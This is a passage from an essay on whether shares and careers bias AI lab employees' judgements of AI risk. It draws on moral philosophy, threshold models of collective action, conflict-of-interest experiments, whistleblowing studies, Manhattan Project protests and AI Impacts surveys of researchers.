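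These side effects do not always favour refusal. Glover conceded that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to accept, and George roughly fits that description. An experienced engineer at a frontier lab is in nearly the opposite position, because other employers want her and her colleagues would notice if she left. Her replacement might be less careful, as in George's case, but is also more likely to be less skilled.

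Some employees instead excuse themselves by saying that their own part is too small to matter. Glover answered this argument with a story about 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now noticeably harms any one villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm rather than as zero.

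If a harm is large enough, even a tiny share of it is serious. Suppose a company's work over two years adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, and 1,000 technical staff contribute equally. Each person's share is a thousandth of a point, or 80,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. If a resignation removes about a third of that share, it prevents about 26,000 of them. Someone who thinks the company lowers the risk would use the same arithmetic to argue for staying.

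Glover replied to Williams using another of Williams's cases, in which a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth himself. If Jim refuses, he avoids killing anyone, but the captives die. Glover thought we can admire the character of a man who cannot bring himself to shoot and still think he chose wrongly. The same distinction applies to resignations, since admiring someone for giving up a fortune is not evidence that her departure made anyone safer.

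### Leaving and speaking up

A resignation can also matter because of how managers and colleagues respond to it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can object and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and more willing to try voice first.

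Employees' objections carry more weight when managers believe they might quit and expect their departure to hurt the company. An engineer whose post would stand empty for a year has more bargaining power than one whom the company could replace in a month. Many people threatening to leave together have still more. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned after staff threatened to leave. Those employees used the threat to restore the company's leader, which shows that staff power need not favour caution.

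Unvested shares make an employee's threat to quit less believable, because managers know what she would lose by leaving. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to be ready to quit, and to keep savings and friendships outside the company so that they can. Following this advice improves an employee's bargaining position even if she never leaves.

Exit weakens voice when the people who care most leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which lost their most demanding customers to road haulage. The managers, who could rely on public money to cover their losses, then heard fewer complaints and had less reason to improve. Suppose three members of a ten-person safety team regularly challenge release decisions. If those three resign, the team loses 30 percent of its staff and nearly all of its dissent. Replacements with the same technical skills may not challenge decisions in the same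 way. The 0.65 person-years in the earlier example do not include this loss of dissent.

Hirschman also saw that, unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car, someone who leaves an organisation that endangers the public still lives with the danger. This gives her a reason to stay and resist. But the worse the organisation becomes, the more important it seems to have a decent person inside, so she may never find a point at which she should leave. She would do better to write down her conditions for leaving while she is still sure of them.

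An employee who stays helps only if she speaks up and someone listens. 80,000 Hours suggests internal complaints, whistleblowing or resignation if an employee sees something really harmful, but warns that these often make no difference or backfire. An employee who argues badly may persuade colleagues that the case for caution is weak. 80,000 Hours also thinks that criticism carries much more weight from a high performer, so it advises employees to spend almost all of their working time doing their jobs well. That advice is easy for a safety researcher to follow, but an engineer who trains larger models would have to earn influence by being good at the work she is worried about.

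### Who will sign second

An employee deciding whether to object in public will want to know how many others will join her. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. Riots were his main example, and strikes were among the other applications he listed. He would expect teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than tenured teachers, because they risk more by being among the few who walk out.

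Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the second person, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first person, and the riot would end with one rioter. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

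Some employees may sign an open letter asking a lab to halt training only if enough colleagues have already signed. If the one who would have signed second has just been promoted, or has quietly resigned, the letter may end with one name instead of a hundred. Outsiders would be wrong to infer from this that the rest of the staff are content.

If F(x) is the share of the group with thresholds of x or less, and r(t) is the share that has acted by time t, then the share acting in the next period is r(t+1) = F(r(t)). The process stops at the first point where F(r) = r. Granovetter considered a group of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just below about 12.2, only about six people end up acting. Just above that value, nearly all of them do. The average threshold is the same in both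 cases, so a survey that reported only the average would not show the difference.

Chance has a similar effect. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37 percent will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14 percent will contain exactly one starter but nobody with a threshold of 1. So just over half of the crowds end with one rioter or none. On this model, staff at one lab could sign a mass petition while staff at another stay silent, even if both groups hold the same range of opinions.

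Granovetter's model probably exaggerates how fragile collective action is, because it assumes that people act exactly when others reach their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people sometimes acted too early or failed to act when they should have, with an average error rate of about 3 percent in one version. These errors removed most of the unpredictability. Groups with nobody willing to go first sometimes started anyway because someone acted too early, and these effects grew with the size of the group. One missing signatory is therefore unlikely to decide the outcome in a company of several thousand, but might in a team of twelve.

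Organisers can also get round a gap by keeping the names secret until enough people have signed. Suppose they promise Granovetter's second crowd that they will publish a letter only if it attracts 50 names. Anyone who needs 49 companions or fewer can then sign safely. Exactly 50 people do, so they publish the letter, and the other 50 join one by one. This works only if staff trust whoever holds the list.

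Quitting is harder to organise than signing. Signing becomes safer as more people do it, because a company can hardly dismiss half its engineers. But an engineer who resigns forfeits the same unvested shares whether she leaves alone or with fifty colleagues. The replaceability argument is still weaker against a joint resignation than an individual one, since fifty vacancies at once take longer to fill than one.

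### Whether worried people should work at a lab

The same considerations apply to someone deciding whether to join. 80,000 Hours summarises its advice as "it's complicated". It recommends considering jobs in safety research, information security and the design of safety policies, where employees have access to the most capable models and to the people who run them. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs, including research on more powerful models, marketing, fundraising and operations, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel very good about helping it succeed. Its main reason is that such work speeds up AI development and leaves less time to reduce the risks.

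80,000 Hours discloses a connection to Anthropic through Karnofsky: its largest funder is his former foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

In the interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, Mowshowitz told Wiblin that 80,000 Hours' guidelines were "very wrong". He accepted that a worried person could reasonably take a safety job at a lab, after checking that the work was real safety work and would not end up making the models more capable. He objected to people who build the dangerous systems themselves to gain experience or influence, and called that position "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger. Wiblin answered that the people 80,000 Hours consults disagree more about this than about most career questions, and that some whose judgement he respects think it would be insane not to take almost any job at a lab.

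The two sides have since moved closer. Mowshowitz was speaking before 80,000 Hours substantially revised its advice in August 2024. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024), a forum post by 80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler announcing the update, explains that the organisation revised its advice because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about such jobs. The earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as an advantage. The revised version says that the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

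80,000 Hours and Mowshowitz still disagree about the value of lab experience. 80,000 Hours thinks lab jobs are among the best places to gain skills and contacts that a person can later use for safety. It quotes an anonymous adviser who argued that one more researcher hardly speeds AI up, since about 6,000 authors attended one leading conference in 2021. Mowshowitz counts only the people who directly advance the most capable models, and estimates that there are hundreds or perhaps the low thousands. If there are 500, one more person adds a share twelve times as large as one more among 6,000. The smaller group seems the better comparison for a job at a frontier lab, because most conference authors have never trained a frontier model. 80,000 Hours is also wary of the adviser's argument, since people could use it to justify unethical acts.

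Mowshowitz also doubts that people keep their original purpose. He told Wiblin that someone who joins such a company will very often be a different person three years later. 80,000 Hours acknowledges the danger and recommends staying in close contact with people outside the company who care about the risks. But it thinks people are unlikely to reverse their views completely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks themselves.

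Other critics reject even the safety jobs. They argue that a respected safety team makes a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter rules while it continues to build larger models. Safety research can also improve the product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models easier to control and more useful, and 80,000 Hours agrees that it arguably sped up the whole field. The critics also say that safety staff have a nearly ceremonial role if they cannot stop a release.

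80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though it acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does. Defenders of these jobs add that engineers may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch with someone who worries about it, and that only insiders can leave a record of ignored warnings or expose reckless conduct. Critics reply that the benefit depends on insiders being willing to act, and ask why they have not done so yet.

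Both sides' claims are more plausible for some jobs than for others. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model reduces a risk no matter who employs her, and adds little to the model's abilities. A researcher who makes the model follow instructions more reliably may help sales as much as safety, and her company would probably have paid for the work anyway. The case for taking a safety job is strongest where the work would not help sell the product, but a commercial company also has the least reason to fund that work.

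## Experiments and records from other professions

The best test of whether pay and careers bias risk estimates would be to give lab shares to some researchers at random, give none to others, and compare their estimates a few years later. Lab employees choose their employer, so comparing them with outsiders cannot separate the effect of the shares from their reasons for joining. Psychologists and economists have run smaller versions of this test in other fields, randomly assigning who gets a stake.

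### Experiments that assign a side by chance

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had 94 people play the two sides of a real Texas lawsuit. Lecture notes by Autor (2006), *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe the procedure. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision, and both players read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without one. If they failed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied. Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, and the other half only after reading it and making their guesses.

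Among pairs who knew their sides from the start, 28 percent failed to settle, against 6 percent of the others. Knowing their sides first also widened the gap between the two players' guesses about the judge by roughly $25,000, or nearly one standard deviation, according to *Self-Persuasion*, a later review of such experiments by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021). All the players had the same facts and the same small reward for accuracy. Those who already had a side seem to have read the testimony in its favour. Autor's notes suggest that the order matters because it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. On that reasoning, an employee who first studied AI risk after joining a lab is more exposed to bias than one who, like Carlsmith, had published his estimate beforehand.

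The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their sides first, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still counted the replication as a success, with a bias in players' judgements about half as large as in the original.

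The original team also tested a remedy. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) gave the same lawsuit to 98 business students and asked some of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of the 23 pairs who did this, 1 failed to settle, compared with 9 of the other 26, and the average gap between the two sides' predictions was about $4,700 instead of $21,800. In an earlier study, warning people about the bias did not help, because they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves. The students who did the exercise may have taken it as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. Still, a lab could copy it with little effort by having the team that wants to release a model write the case against releasing it.

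Students playing litigants might be a poor guide to professionals whose rules demand impartiality. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, therefore gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Half the auditors read that they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were judging, and half that they had been hired by an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those assigned to the investor. The experiment may understate the bias, because the client was imaginary and the auditors had reason to be on their guard. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "bias" in its title.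 But the two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly, so the evidence on working professionals rests on one modest result.

In a second experiment, the same researchers tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four, in which two people played the buyer and seller of a company and the other two each advised one of them. After advising their clients, the advisers wrote private valuations that only the experimenter would see. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of that figure. On average, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. On average, sellers' advisers thought it had raised their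 valuation by $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million.

How the advisers were paid made no significant difference. Those who received a flat $9 showed the bias, as did those who received a share of the client's result or could hope for more business from the client. In a third experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and their private valuations again leaned towards the client, whether or not adviser and client had talked beforehand.

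This result is a problem for Scholl's proposal that labs pay risk evaluators in cash, because it suggests that working on someone's behalf is enough to bias a judgement. But it is weak evidence that equity is harmless. The experiment split 56 advisers among three pay schemes that differed by a few dollars, and it could not have detected how several million dollars might affect an engineer's judgement over four years. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

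Schwardmann and his co-authors studied the question outside the laboratory, at four international debating tournaments where 473 debaters argued for or against motions on subjects such as immigration and the regulation of technology companies. Debaters were assigned sides at random and had 15 minutes to prepare. Before anyone had spoken, the two sides' answers to questions about relevant facts already differed by 7 percentage points, with each side's answers favoring its assigned position. Their estimates of how likely each side was to win the same debate in other rooms also differed by 6 points. The tournament's judges, who had no side to defend, gave factual answers about midway between the two sides', so each side had moved by three or four points.

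Hearing the other side for an hour did not bring the debaters' views closer together. The gaps afterwards were 5 and 8 points, and neither change was statistically significant. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 euros to 50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts but were just as overconfident about the strength of their side. The effects averaged a fifth of those in comparable laboratory studies, which suggests that laboratory results overstate the problem.

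Lab executives and policy staff spend years arguing their company's case. The bias might build up, or it might fade as they hear better objections. The tournament data extend only to the next day, when most of the bias remained. Unlike the debaters, lab staff also chose their side, often because they already agreed with it.

In most of these experiments somebody knew the right answer, such as the judge's award in the lawsuit or the professors' valuation of the company. Nobody can score an estimate of extinction risk in time for the score to be useful, but researchers could still measure bias. The lawsuit experiment compared people who learned their side early with people who learned it late, and that comparison would have worked without the judge's award. Comparing people who joined a lab with people who turned down an offer wouldn't require a right answer either. Researchers could also score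 employees on forecasts that can be checked within months, such as whether a new safeguard will withstand attack, and see whether the errors tend to favour the company.

### When disclosure backfires

Karnofsky and Carlsmith both told readers about their financial interest in Anthropic. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah noted in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on this kind of disclosure.

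*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest by having nearly 150 students play a game with jars of coins. One player saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. An adviser who had seen the jar up close sent a suggestion. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about this incentive and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure raised their average guess from about $17 to $18 and reduced their earnings.

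The researchers gave two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice has more reason to exaggerate. She may also feel morally free to exaggerate because she has given a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further studies.

Later experiments disagree about how general the problem is, because feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers reputations to protect and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) responded that the studies more favourable to disclosure had made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose.

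An employee who sincerely believes that her lab's model is safe gives her listeners no lie to detect. They are better off knowing that she owns shares in the lab, but they still have to decide how far to discount her opinion, and the people in the coin experiment discounted too little. Disclosure helps more when it comes with something listeners can check, such as the test results behind her opinion.

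### Bankers' houses and tobacco reviews

Unlike the experiments, records of what professionals did at work involve real careers and money, but it is much harder to tell from them what caused what.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. One account of the crisis holds that the people who did this knew house prices would fall and carried on because their bonuses rewarded them. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this account by using public records to trace the personal property dealings of 400 mid-level managers in the business, drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. It compared them with financial analysts who covered other industries and lawyers who did not specialise in property. A manager who privately expected a crash could have sold a second home, moved somewhere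 cheaper or put off buying.

On average, the managers did none of these things, and they seem to have believed in what they were selling. During the boom of 2004 to 2006 they were, if anything, more likely than the comparison groups to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one, and their property performed worse.

It is hard to infer the managers' beliefs from their home purchases, mainly because people also buy houses to live in. A manager with a large bonus might buy one by the sea despite doubts about the market. Cheng, Raina and Xiong considered income as an explanation, but we cannot tell from purchase records what a buyer was thinking. Even if the managers sincerely believed in the market, we cannot tell from the data why they did. Their pay may have shaped their beliefs, the industry may have attracted optimists, or they may have made the same mistake as millions of other buyers.

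Evidence about the executives above them is mixed. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that bank chief executives did not sell down their shares ahead of the crisis, which is consistent with an honest mistake. But *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had taken out more than $2 billion in bonuses and share sales since 2000, so they could do well personally even though their banks collapsed.

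People at AI labs sometimes argue that they would hardly build something they expected to kill them. The example of the managers' houses gives reason to doubt how much this proves. The managers had their own savings at stake and knew mortgages professionally, and they were still wrong. People who bear a risk have a motive to judge it correctly, but they can still misjudge it. The argument does count against the charge that lab staff secretly know the danger and are hiding it for money.

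The tobacco record shows a far stronger association between money and opinion. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews, whose authors all had access to much the same body of studies. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. When Barnes and Bero accounted for each review's quality, date, topic and whether it was peer-reviewed, the industry tie was the only factor that predicted the conclusion.

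Selective funding can produce this pattern without changing anybody's mind, just as selective hiring can inside a lab. Ten of the 75 reviewers without ties also doubted the harm. If the same proportion held across a field of 240 scientists, there would be 32 doubters, and a tobacco company that funded only those would have reviewers almost unanimously on its side. Barnes and Bero's data cannot show whether funding changed reviewers' opinions or went to people who already held them. Either way, a funded reviewer's agreement with the industry is poor evidence that the industry is right. The distinction matters mainly to someone trying to reform the system. Removing the money should help if it changes minds, but if companies choose reviewers who already agree with them, somebody else must do the choosing.

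Research on medicines shows a similar but weaker tendency. A 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Some of the difference may not be due to bias, because manufacturers may mainly sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work. The tobacco case was extreme, and it would be unfair to apply its numbers to AI labs. Many lab employees say publicly that their own product could be catastrophic, while hardly any tobacco-funded reviewers said this about tobacco.

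Scientists eventually settled whether passive smoking does harm, and house prices fell within a few years of the managers' purchases, so critics of both groups could point to the outcome. Critics of the AI labs will not have that kind of evidence in time.

### Employees who expose fraud

Employees may see a problem clearly and still say nothing. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines American companies that regulators accused of misstating their accounts. These companies granted ordinary staff more stock options during the misreporting than in the years before and after, and more than comparable companies did. The accused companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

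Options reward employees for staying silent about fraud because their value depends on the share price staying above a fixed exercise price. An employee who can buy shares at $40 when the market price is $60 would gain $20 per option by exercising now. If she reports fraud and the share price falls to $35, she loses that entire gain, while a shareholder loses about 40 percent. The early Anthropic options have such a low exercise price that they behave almost like ordinary shares, so the same fall would reduce their value by only about 40 percent.

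Call, Kedia and Rajgopal read the pattern as managers buying silence, but other explanations are possible. A company that inflates its profits also inflates its share price, which makes options a cheap way to pay people. Staff at a company that seems to be thriving may ask for options. Companies that grant many options may also treat staff well in other ways, or employ people who trust management and so look less closely. The study did not assign options at random, and it covered only misreporting that somebody eventually caught.

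People who do speak up often harm their careers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator (7 percent). In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or ending up with much less responsibility. Given these consequences, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found it surprising that employees came forward at all.

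The 82 percent comes from employees' own accounts of the most serious cases and leaves out people who raised a concern quietly and saw a manager fix it, so it is not the chance that any given complaint leads to punishment. In wider surveys of American workers by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a non-profit, about a fifth of employees who reported misconduct said in 2013 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79 percent said so in 2020. Working life is unlikely to have changed that much in seven years, so the answers probably depend heavily on how the survey defines retaliation and whom it asks. Retaliation is common enough that a cautious employee would expect some, but nobody has a reliable general rate.

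Money can encourage disclosure as well as silence. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim part of the money recovered. In the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent in other industries. Health-care fraud may also be easier for staff to spot, since a nurse can see that a clinic is billing for treatment it never gave. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same researchers, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. The estimate relies on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to change auditors and so brought them under unusual scrutiny. An industry with few public complaints may therefore still have many undisclosed problems.

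Lab employees worried about AI risk are in a harder position than employees who discover fraud. A false invoice breaks a known law, and a court can confirm that it is false. An engineer who thinks the next training run is too dangerous may have no broken rule to report and no document that proves her right, only a judgement that competent colleagues reject. She may damage her career over a mistake, or be right and never be able to prove it. The fraud studies apply more directly to an employee who knows that her company misreported a safety test or skipped one it had promised.

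### Two protests against the atomic bomb

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had no company shares to lose, and they are the closest precedent for people who build a weapon or technology that they think could endanger the world.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on the bomb in Britain because he feared that Germany would build one first and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. In early 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory. By his account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at a dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their attempt to build a bomb, so he asked to leave.

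He asked only to leave. He did not try to stop the project, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. Security officers confronted him with a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, much of which he disproved, and a box of his papers vanished on the journey home. His academic career survived. He returned to a post in Liverpool and later moved into medical physics. The project employed thousands of scientists and engineers, and there is no sign that losing one physicist delayed the bomb.

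His influence came later, through his work on arms control. In 1955 he signed Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto against nuclear war, and in 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control in private. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Historians cannot easily separate the effect of those meetings on later treaties from other causes. Scientists also did not need to have resigned to take part, since several prominent campaigners for arms control had stayed at Los Alamos until the end of the war.

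Rotblat explained why he left in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, written largely from memory four decades after the events. He also described why colleagues with similar doubts had stayed. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to object afterwards. Some feared for their careers. But he thought most of the scientists had no such doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat's account fits leogao's impression of OpenAI, that the wish to achieve something great can be as strong a reason to stay as money.

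Many other scientists had joined the project for the same reason as Rotblat, to stay ahead of a dangerous rival. When the rival dropped out, nearly all of them kept working, because by then the project had other purposes and they had other reasons to stay. An AI researcher who says she would stop if competitors stopped may mean it, and still find other reasons to continue if they did.

In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American atomic bomb programme in 1939, circulated a petition to President Truman at the project's Chicago laboratory. It asked that the United States not use atomic bombs against Japan unless it had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it urged Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard had softened an earlier draft to attract more signatures, and 70 people, including him,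 signed the final version of 17 July. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, opposed circulating it there.

Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as colleagues had urged. It passed through Groves's office and reached the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, around 1 August, while Truman was abroad. Truman almost certainly never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Groves had long kept Szilard under surveillance, and that month he was looking for evidence that Szilard had broken security rules. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the bombing, the Army classified it as secret.

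Officials did have a measure of opinion at the laboratory, a poll of 150 of its scientists taken that July. In it, 15 percent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 46 percent wanted a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Another 26 percent preferred a demonstration in America before Japanese observers, and 13 percent opposed any military use in that war. Readers could count the 46 percent as supporting the bomb's use or as asking for restraint, depending on their own view. An AI lab that surveys its staff about slowing down will get results just as open to interpretation unless it asks about a specific decision.

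The same scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. In July 1945, their petition had to go through a chain of command that could hold it until it no longer mattered. After the war, Szilard and many others lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in controlling atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. The scientists had allies among politicians who wanted civilian control for their own reasons.

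AI employees are in a stronger position than the Chicago scientists were. They can go to the press or to lawmakers without facing a wartime secrecy law, and their employers compete for staff and customers. They also have more at stake personally. The Chicago scientists were trying to protect people in Japanese cities and a world that might face an arms race. A lab employee who fears extinction is also trying to protect herself and her family, but she may have to give up a fortune to do it.

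## Surveys of AI researchers and studies of changing their minds

If shares and careers make lab staff underrate the danger, their estimates should be lower than those of equally informed people with nothing to gain. No published survey seems able to test this. The large surveys cover AI researchers in general, most of whom have never worked at a frontier lab, and the published results don't relate answers to share ownership. The surveys do provide a baseline for judging lab employees' statements, and they show how much estimates depend on how the question is asked.

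### What researchers say about the risk

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It asked respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave a chance of at least 25 percent.

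The table compares the four rounds. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The last column gives the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of the worst outcome | Even odds of machines outperforming people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
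| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question, about long-run effects that are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The median doubled in the last round, but opinion probably moved much less, since the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People answer such questions in round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5 or 10 percent. If 49 out of 100 researchers say 10 or more and the rest say 5 or less, the median is 5, and it would rise to 10 if just two people changed their answer from 5 to 10.

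The wording of the question can also double the median. In 2023 AI Impacts put four versions of the question to different researchers. According to its *FAQ*, three versions produced a median of 5 percent, and the fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, produced a median of 10 percent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. The group's answers are therefore inconsistent, although no individual contradicted themselves, since each version went to different people.

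Forecasts of progress depend on wording even more. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. When AI Impacts asked them when every occupation could be automated, which sounds like nearly the same event, their answer was 2098. A change of wording can shift a whole group's estimates by as much as a move from 5 to 10 percent, so a shift that small in one person's estimate after a conversation is poor evidence of persuasion.

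The low response rate is a more serious problem. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people in 2024 and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the 51 percent among respondents would correspond to about 34 percent of everyone invited. If they were three times as likely, it would correspond to about 26 percent. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) raised this objection to the previous round, arguing that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) checked for such a bias and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits that can be looked up, such as seniority, but the opinions of people who did not reply remain unknown.

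At least one sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 round and declined to take part. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In his view, asking respondents for the probability of extinction suggests to them that it deserves a number. Portfolio cites a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3 percent named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a person can put extinction at 10 percent when asked and still worry more about faked videos. In AI Impacts' own survey, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with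 badly chosen goals.

Comparing surveys is harder still, because people use words such as "doom" and "catastrophe" differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people mean literal extinction and others include lesser disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continued. But the study's examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which humanity would easily survive.

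Even researchers who take the risk seriously don't agree on what to do about it. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 34 percent said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 29 percent preferred the current pace and 34 percent a slower one. Support for more safety research is much broader. In 2016, 47 percent of researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. The figure was 68 percent in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 72 percent in AI Impacts' 2024 round. Zhang's survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, trustworthy and obedient to their operators' intentions, so a researcher could want all of that without thinking extinction at all likely. Zhang's respondents gave extremely bad long-run outcomes a median probability of 2 percent, lower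 than in any of AI Impacts' rounds, though AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* noted that the question was not identical.

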